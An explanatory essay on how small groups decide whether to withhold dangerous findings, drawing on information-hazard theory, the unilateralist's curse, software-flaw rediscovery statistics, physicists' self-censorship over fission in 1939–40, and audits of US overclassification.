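# How small groups decide to keep dangerous findings secret, and where those decisions go wrong

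## What it means to withhold a dangerous finding

Withholding a finding means deciding not to publish it, or publishing it late, in part, or only to chosen people. The question arises when a few people have a result that could help others do serious harm. Physicists faced it in 1939 over nuclear fission, virologists in 2011 over laboratory strains of bird flu, and AI companies in 2026 over weaknesses in encryption. The discoverers often make the decision themselves, perhaps with an editor or an official, and they may make it before anyone else knows there is a decision to make.

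A group that has made a dangerous finding can do more than publish it in full or keep it secret for good. It can delay publication, for instance until a manufacturer has repaired a flaw. It can also publish the document with some passages removed (redaction), or give the full finding only to applicants whom a named body has vetted (managed access).

The hard cases are dual-use findings, results that help people do good but could also help them do serious harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named this danger an "information hazard", a risk that arises because true information spreads, or may spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Among the forms Bostrom distinguished is the data hazard, which lies in specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without such details, since a competent developer may need only the idea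 of building a fission bomb. An attention hazard can arise even from published material, when someone points out which of the many known routes to harm is the most promising. Redaction therefore gives limited protection, because removing the data from a paper leaves the idea in it, and a public quarrel over the deletion draws more attention to it.

People with a dual-use finding can make an error of release, by publishing something that does more harm than good, or an error of withholding, by keeping secret something that would have done more good than harm.

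In biology, people cannot tell dangerous results from safe ones by inspection, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. If they could, both errors would be rare. An innocent discovery about how a common drug works could help someone alter a pathogen to resist it, while an alarming result may prompt the work that removes the danger. Most findings also build on open literature, so each paper supplies only part of what an attacker would need, and that part matters more if it was the hardest to find. The hazard depends on who reads the paper, and it changes as techniques get cheaper. A lone terrorist without the money, equipment or practical skill may be unable to use information that a hostile state could turn into a weapon. American policy on dual-use research covers seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and Lewis and colleagues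 think it is easy to imagine hazardous work that the policy does not cover.

The mousepox case discussed by Lewis and colleagues shows how far informed people can disagree about publishing a dangerous finding. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that they had added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the paper could help someone make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Some experts later credited the paper with spurring the search for smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Another group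 at the researchers' institution thought the outcome predictable and the experiment unnecessary. Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution because the worst case threatens civilization, so the reasons for disclosure may have to be stronger than usual.

### The case for withholding

Someone who is unsure whether to publish a finding has a reason to wait, because they can still publish it later but can't take it back once it is out. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it.

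The number of holders matters as well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a situation in which *N* people can each take some step alone, such as publishing, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Let the true value of publishing be negative. Each holder estimates that value with some random error and publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. If *p* is the chance that one holder makes this mistake, and the holders err independently, then all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one publishes is

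P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 10%, the chance of a wrongful release is 10% with one holder, 41% with five, and 65% (1 − 0.9^10) with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or leans towards publishing. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people make estimates, the further the highest one tends to lie above the truth. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates the goods wins them and overpays. Bostrom and colleagues call their version the unilateralist's curse. In their numerical example, each holder has roughly a 16% chance of misjudging, and four holders are enough to bring the chance of release to about one half.

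In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues, who use this as a historical example, think it may be too early to say whether publishing was an error.

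They propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy: a holder who could act alone should become less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Holders can most obviously do this by talking to one another, but a holder may not know who the others are, and describing the finding to them may itself be the disclosure in dispute. A holder can also make the correction alone, by reasoning that their decision to publish changes the outcome only if everybody else has held back, and that this restraint is evidence against publishing. In one worked case, the true value of publishing and the errors in holders' estimates are both drawn from a standard normal distribution. A sole holder should then publish if their estimate is above zero, one of two holders if it is above 0.54, and one of four if it is above 1.

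Because this correction is possible, some writers have objected to how people use the argument. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the view that the curse afflicts agents however they reason. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply, observes that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. This warning matters because the same arithmetic applies to people who can block an action.

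Now suppose that publication would do good, but ten people must all consent to it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one does is again 65%, but this time the group wrongly withholds the finding. Bostrom and colleagues regard such "spoiling" as the same problem in reverse, and point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A group that alone holds a finding, and publishes only by unanimous consent, is in the same position. Its most fearful member can block publication, and outsiders can't overrule that member because they don't have the finding.

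A majority vote looks like the cure. Six or more of the ten would make the same independent 10% mistake about once in 7,000 decisions. But colleagues who read the same briefings and want to agree do not err independently. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to a close group's drive for agreement when it overrides the members' judgement of the alternatives. If the ten always err together, their vote is worth one person's opinion and the chance of a mistake goes back to 10%. (Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse in the same way: ten holders who always agree release wrongly 10% of the time, not 65%.)

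### The case against withholding

Hiding a finding from attackers also hides it from the doctors and engineers who could prepare a defence, and from critics who could check whether it is true and as dangerous as its holders believe. Lewis and colleagues argue that misplaced secrecy can slow the response to an emergency and make accidents more likely, because well-meaning people stumble into dangers nobody has described to them. They also put a high value on information that clarifies how large a hazard is, which fewer people can produce when a finding is kept secret.

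Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is worth pursuing, as Bostrom points out, and a ban can make a dull book a bestseller. Lewis and colleagues think this danger is greatest when the argument is already public.

Even a well-kept secret does not last, because someone else independently rediscovers the finding. If the chance of rediscovery is *r* in every year, the finding stays exclusive for *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. The best evidence on *r* comes from studies of software flaws, which have dated records, especially two studies from 2017.

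*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), uses data on 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private research group collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016, and the collection served as a stand-in for a government's stockpile. Three analysts searched public databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had since found and disclosed each flaw. Ablon and Bogart then calculated the share of still-secret flaws that became public in each one-year interval. The median share was 5.7%, which compounds to a 25% chance of rediscovery within five years (1 − 0.943^5).

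The 25% is probably too low for any single secret. The yearly shares varied widely around the median, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. As Ablon explained in a conference talk of the same title, the stock at each count also included flaws the group had found during that same interval, so some had been at risk for only weeks or months. Ablon and Bogart's other analysis followed 127 flaws individually from the date of discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and the estimated mean life was 6.9 years. If the yearly risk is constant, as they assume, that mean implies a chance of rediscovery of about 13.5% a year and 52% within five years.

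*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used reports made to software developers to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, counting a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The first version, summarized in July 2017 in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. At 15% a year, the chance of rediscovery over five years is 56%. By October the team had cut the one-year figure to 12.7%, after checking the Chrome browser's records by hand and finding that many apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revised data cover 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. The rates were 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL (where record-keeping was poor), 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating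 system.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Rediscovered within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median yearly loss from a stockpile | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised overall rate | 49% | 74% |
| 13.5% | Implied by Ablon and Bogart's mean life of 6.9 years | 52% | 77% |
| 15% | Herr and Schneier, low end of the July estimate | 56% | 80% |
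| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 71% | 92% |

Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the headline rates to different questions and different data. The RAND flaws came from a group that wanted working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart counted only discoveries that became public. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever any two parties found the same flaw, and they studied heavily examined open-source software whose makers mostly pay for reports. Compounding their rate also gives only a rough estimate. More than 60% of the rediscovery in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that survives the first month is less likely to be rediscovered than a constant *r* implies. But people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, so later rediscoveries aren't counted.

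Together, the two studies suggest a rate of about half within five years for software in that period. Both predate the large-scale use of AI to find flaws, which could push the rate up, and neither gives a value of *r* for a genetic sequence or an attack on a cipher. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out another limit of the RAND figure. Public disclosures don't measure what critics of government stockpiles worry about most, which is that rivals will find the same flaw and keep it secret, or that thieves will steal it.

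How much rediscovery weakens the case for secrecy depends on who the adversaries are. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few highly skilled adversaries probably know an easily found result already or soon will, so sharing it widely mostly helps the defenders. But publishing even an easy result can be dangerous when adversaries are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

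### Which errors come to light

When holders mistakenly publish a finding, somebody may use it to cause harm, in which case the victims notice and investigators can sometimes trace the method back to its source. When they mistakenly withhold one, another laboratory may never develop a drug based on it, or an engineer may never hear of a flaw they would have repaired, and nobody reports these losses. Outsiders therefore can't tell a mistaken decision to withhold from a correct one, and mostly the holders can't either.

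A group that has withheld twenty findings therefore has little way of knowing how many it should have published. It also has a motive to withhold too much, because it can expect blame for a visible disaster but hardly any for a benefit that never arrived. The size of this effect is hard to measure because wrongly withheld findings are hard to identify. But some harmful releases also go unnoticed, since attackers seldom cite their sources, and advocates of secrecy cannot point to the attacks it prevented.

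Mistaken decisions to withhold a finding sometimes come to light. Someone else may rediscover the finding and publish it, which lets everyone see the effects. Officials may review old files and find overclassification, the marking of government information as secret, or more secret, than the rules justify. The holders may also share their material. After researchers withheld the sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin in 2013, other laboratories received the strains, and their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Such corrections can take years, and they depend on luck or the holders' goodwill. Outside review, by people who neither made the decision nor answer to those who did, can provide a check while the finding is still secret.

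## Physicists and nuclear fission, 1939 to 1954

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to restrict publication on nuclear energy years before anyone discovered fission. In England in the mid-1930s, he realized that if one neutron could make a nucleus give off two, and each of those struck another nucleus, the reaction would multiply and might release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He found that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and the secrecy alien to science, and that some suspected Szilard wanted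 money from his patent.

### Szilard's campaign

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. If fission released neutrons, uranium might sustain his chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

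On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose Paris group he believed was already studying fission. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

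Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing independently. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked this but agreed to abide by the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication. When he saw the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

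While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to recruit others. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban, cabled Paris on 31 March to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on the same problem promised support, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the scheme. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could make a bomb and that physicists could keep important results from the military, but he went along.

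The French turned the plan down. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, and his group expected reactors long before bombs, since nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare fissionable form of uranium. They needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. The pact seemed implausible to them because, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department were promoting it. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with already announcing their result. After an exchange of cables, Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

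Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits that paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Any one team could break the pact by publishing, as in the unilateralist's curse. The French misjudged the danger, but they also doubted that the others would keep their word, and Fermi's letter had given them reason to. Only Columbia and Paris were then doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between those two might have lasted for a while. Weart thinks the French would have found the scheme more plausible if a leading scientist had written to them, so a cable from Fermi or Bohr might have secured such an agreement.

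### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly continued, but Szilard withheld his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper in which he found a strong possibility of building a reactor from uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it. Tate (1940) confirmed in a letter of 14 February that the journal would hold the manuscript until Szilard released it.

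Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would take over the job of keeping fission research secret. He suggested paying extra to young physicists who gave up publishing, since they still had reputations to make. In April an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, with no action by the government.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. At a meeting of its research council, he proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of the subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors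 would send him any paper on fission, and he would mail it to a few physicists for comment. The committee would clear harmless papers for publication and show the rest only to a limited number of researchers. It would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

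Breit described the committee's workings to Weart in a 1975 interview, *Gregory Breit*. The committee's official subject was isotopes, because Breit did not want to mention uranium. He wrote to Fermi, Eugene Wigner, Harold Urey and others, whom he trusted without any official clearance, but left Szilard out because there was some prejudice against Szilard. Several of the people judging the papers were thus doing fission research themselves. They understood the danger better than an outsider would have, but nobody independent of them reviewed what they withheld. The scheme was voluntary, so an author who disagreed could in principle still refuse to withhold a paper.

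Such a scheme depends on somebody recognizing that a paper is dangerous. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn the common form of uranium, in several steps, into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described what Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard told Turner that he had a secret paper of his own, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

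On 15 June the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first of Turner's steps, the production of neptunium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem, so they saw no reason to withhold it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support for his committee. But the experimental result was now in print, and a reader who had independently thought of Turner's idea could have combined the two.

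The committee intended to publish the withheld papers one day, and the journal's editor, Tate, decided when. Letters quoted in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) show how he did it. In March 1946 he sent 18 withheld papers and letters for publication, including two from 1941 on the discovery of plutonium, and offered Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop him. Condon replied three weeks later that he agreed more delay would do "actual harm" to research, but because of the "spy scare hysteria" he advised Tate to ask Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the project's declassification committee.

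Tate told Tolman that it was probably a little late to stop the letters, and that the Smyth Report had already indicated everything in them. Tolman guessed that officials would clear most of the material but might want a few items removed, and suggested consulting the man in charge of declassification. No surviving correspondence shows whether Tate did so. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, appeared in the April issue.

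### Whether the silence worked

The best evidence that withholding helped concerns graphite. A reactor of the kind Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. But Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, also asked Fermi to keep it quiet. In Germany, Walther Bothe and a colleague measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded, in a report of January 1941, that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. German physicists abandoned graphite for heavy water, and they never had enough of it.

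Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, agrees that the German effort might have gone differently, and calls the carbon report probably the most important paper the Americans withheld. Nobody can test whether publication would have had this effect. German physicists would have learned from the figure that their own measurement was wrong, but it would not have given them the uranium, factories or money for a bomb.

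Keeping the American result on carbon secret was valuable only because Bothe made a mistake, which Pegram could not have foreseen. Had Bothe measured correctly, German physicists would have rediscovered the result within a year. The secrecy also left friendly scientists in error. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were already committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

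Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. In a remark quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, a colleague of the head of the Soviet project, recalled that the complete lack of American response to Flerov's discovery was one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project.

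The gap was fairly easy for Flerov to notice. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

It is less clear how much difference Flerov's inference made. The army recalled him in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already proposed military use of atomic energy in February 1941, drawing on research papers mostly published abroad. Maslov could learn from published papers that a uranium chain reaction was possible, while Flerov could infer from the missing ones that the Americans were taking it seriously.

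### Two secret calculations

Secrecy kept German physicists from receiving a correction to their graphite measurement, and it could keep corrections from American scientists too. From 1940 the administrators of American war research told each scientist only what his or her task required, a rule known as compartmentalization. Quist traces it to civilian scientists who wanted to convince the armed services that they could keep secrets. The Army later enforced the rule so strictly in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, that it significantly delayed the work at least once. It also allegedly nearly caused a nuclear accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

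Before the first test in July 1945, physicists on the project asked whether a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire by heating the air so much that nitrogen nuclei reacted with one another and the reaction spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the answer in a secret report, LA-602, which they did not finish until 1946. They argued that the reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent.

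Where the three physicists did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains, they wrote in the abstract, which is quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They added that only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could heat the air to the temperatures in question.

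They were right, and Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, judges that they refuted the danger fairly definitively. They could do this in a closed group because they relied on well-established physics and needed only an upper limit. Exaggerating every danger made that conclusion more secure, though it would have made a prediction inaccurate. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

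Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said in an interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. People outside the project, who would also have suffered in a catastrophe, had no opportunity to ask about the risk before the test.

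On 1 March 1954 the Los Alamos laboratory tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

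The usual explanation is that the designers neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this false. They work at Los Alamos, where recent calculations with modern computer codes showed that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory independently got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real fault, perhaps in the equations describing how the materials behaved, and they think nobody may ever fully understand it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had used the usual explanation to illustrate how experts can go wrong with a model that leaves something out, and wrote that lithium-7 had supplied the bulk of the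 explosion's energy.

The old explanation was believable because physicists had hardly studied the relevant reaction of lithium-7 before the test. One of the first papers on it came out on the day of the explosion. Its estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern one, based mostly on existing measurements.

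If the wrong prediction had come from lithium-7, both secrecy and missing data would have contributed to it. According to Bates and Chadwick, physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to expect the reaction. An outsider might have made the July estimate earlier if they had known that anyone needed it. If the equations for the materials were at fault, outsiders in 1954 may have had nothing better to offer. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say how much secrecy contributed to the error.

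However, the designers had also estimated a maximum yield. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo*, a history of the test, that scientists on the task force running it had specifically asked for this estimate. On 18 February the designers replied by radio that the maximum was 15 megatons, which was "not expected" but should be allowed for in safety planning. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded its scientific group, had already set aircraft distances for an even larger explosion. But when the physicist Stirling Colgate designed instruments for the test, he asked senior colleagues which measurements would explain a yield far below the prediction, according to the *Biographical Memoir of Stirling Colgate* (2020).

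The designers' upper limit held, as the limit on atmospheric ignition had, but it did not protect the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik even at the expected yield, because the cloud would still have been enormous. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the winds. In internal messages that the public did not see, the task force's command told the commission's headquarters that the winds had differed little from the forecast. Its weather officers also complained internally to their commander that Strauss's statement had made them look bad.

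The mistaken story about lithium-7 lasted much longer. For decades, people with access to the secret records repeated it in internal Los Alamos documents, and it also appeared in popular books. According to a list of papers in *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026), Los Alamos used a classified journal to publish the detailed studies that overturned the story. Readers without a security clearance must therefore take the correction on trust.

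## How often the US classification system keeps secrets wrongly

In 1940, while Breit's committee was asking physicists to hold back papers on fission, President Franklin Roosevelt issued the executive order that began the modern American system for classifying government information. Officials now make millions of decisions under that system each year, and auditors have tried to count how many are wrong. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) report that every government inquiry into the problem since 1940 has found widespread overclassification, in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Nobody has established the actual rate, and the figures people cite range from about a quarter of classified material to 90%.

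### How a document becomes secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to spare anyone embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

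The first decision to make a piece of information secret is called an "original" classification. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can make one. The number of such officials fell from 2,378 in fiscal year 2010 to 1,661 in fiscal year 2024, according to the *2010 Report to the President* and the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. Original classifiers record their decisions in guides that list what kinds of information to protect, at what level, and for how long.

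Almost all classified documents come from "derivative" classification, which anyone with a security clearance can do. An analyst who paraphrases a paragraph of a Secret report in an email must mark that part of the email Secret and cite the report. The analyst does not reassess whether releasing the information would cause harm. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. With about 840 derivative decisions for each original one, an original classifier's mistake can spread to hundreds of documents even when their writers follow the rules.

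These totals are rough. The National Security Agency's reported count fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal 2002 to 7 in fiscal 2003 because the agency had stopped counting emails. The oversight office has not published a government-wide count for any year after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor.

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding to classify it.

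### How it stops being secret

Records of permanent historical value generally lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but agencies can win exemptions for particular kinds of information, such as intelligence methods. The president can declassify records sooner, and Congress can press for their release. In a law for fiscal 2022, Congress directed the intelligence agencies to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That wording left the agencies to judge what was appropriate. In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still listed two important sets of records as secret: a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence officers had told the president about al-Qaeda, and 17 interview transcripts. The commission that investigated the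 attacks had wanted the public to see them.

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document. The agency has a year to reply. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days to decide. After a final refusal or a missed deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Employees with clearances can also challenge a marking they think is wrong and appeal to the same panel.

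### What the audits measured

For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices close to the Secretary of Defense. It questioned the classification of 29 (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92 (83%), though the report elsewhere gives the number with errors as 93. GAO could not draw a random sample because nobody knew how many classified documents the Defense Department held, and it warned that the results do not describe the department as a whole.

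Marking errors are often clerical. In 42% of the documents, the writer had not properly identified the sources of the classified information, and in 25% the declassification instructions were wrong. Whether a document is marked correctly doesn't show whether its contents need protection. The 83% figure therefore measures how carefully officials filled in the labels, and only the 26% figure bears on wrongful secrecy.

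Even the 26% figure only counts documents that GAO had doubts about. GAO sent its questions to the five offices, and three of them replied, covering 17 of the 29 documents. For 13 of those 17, GAO had asked whether all the information marked secret needed to be. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document was marked too high. They gave no opinion on three and apparently stood by the other four. The offices therefore admitted needless secrecy in about 5% of the sample, which is a minimum because two offices did not reply.

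Another audit in 2006 came closer to measuring wrongful secrecy. Over several years, agencies had removed records from the open shelves of the National Archives on security grounds, and the Information Security Oversight Office checked a sample of the removals. It judged 24% clearly inappropriate and 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. The office's director, J. William Leonard, wrote in his *Director's Message* that trained classifiers who had the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

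Unlike most audits, this one tested whether each record deserved to be secret. But the records were old, many had been open to the public, and reviewers had singled them out as possibly sensitive. The sample cannot support FAS's reading of the result as a snapshot of classification throughout the government, because a reviewer deciding whether to withdraw a Cold War file from the shelf faces a different question from an analyst marking a new email.

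Later official reviews mostly went back to counting marking errors. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general found "classification discrepancies" in 70% of the documents examined and errors in every email. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the review superficial because it examined how officials classify but hardly considered what they classify and why. One obstacle was that the government had no generally accepted definition of overclassification. In fiscal 2024 the oversight office found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 documents from five agencies, most often a missing list of sources. The fall from 70% to 34% is weak evidence of improvement because the two reviews covered different agencies, and four of the five agencies in the 2024 review mainly used secrets that had originated elsewhere.

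Officials' estimates of overclassification are higher than anything the auditors found. In 2004 a deputy under secretary of defense told Congress that perhaps 50% of information was overclassified. Her figure included documents that deserved some protection but at a lower level, such as a Top Secret paper that should have been Secret. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. A Defense Department task force on scientific secrecy reported in 1970 that it could be beneficial to cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%. Goitein and Shapiro collect many such remarks. These estimates deserve some weight, because the speakers had seen the secrets and had little reason to exaggerate their own institutions' failings. But they are impressions, and the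 speakers did not all mean the same thing by overclassification.

### The appeals panel's record

The nearest thing to an error rate comes from the appeals panel, whose members read the disputed documents and decide whether they should stay secret. The panel ruled on 3,168 documents from 1996 to 2019, according to the National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). It released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency entirely on 803, so it overruled the agency at least partly on 75% of the documents. In fiscal 2024, the latest year with published results, the share was 79%.

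The share of documents on which the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel fully upheld agencies' decisions has varied widely. It was 17% for the panel's first 151 documents, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. It was about a third in 2002, according to the panel's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), and 74% in 2004, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY2004 Annual Report*.

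| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 1996 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% | Information Security Oversight Office |
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% | Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel |
| Fiscal 2004 | about 160 | 7% | 19% | 74% | National Archives |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% | National Archives |
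| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% | National Archives |
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% | National Archives |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% | Information Security Oversight Office |

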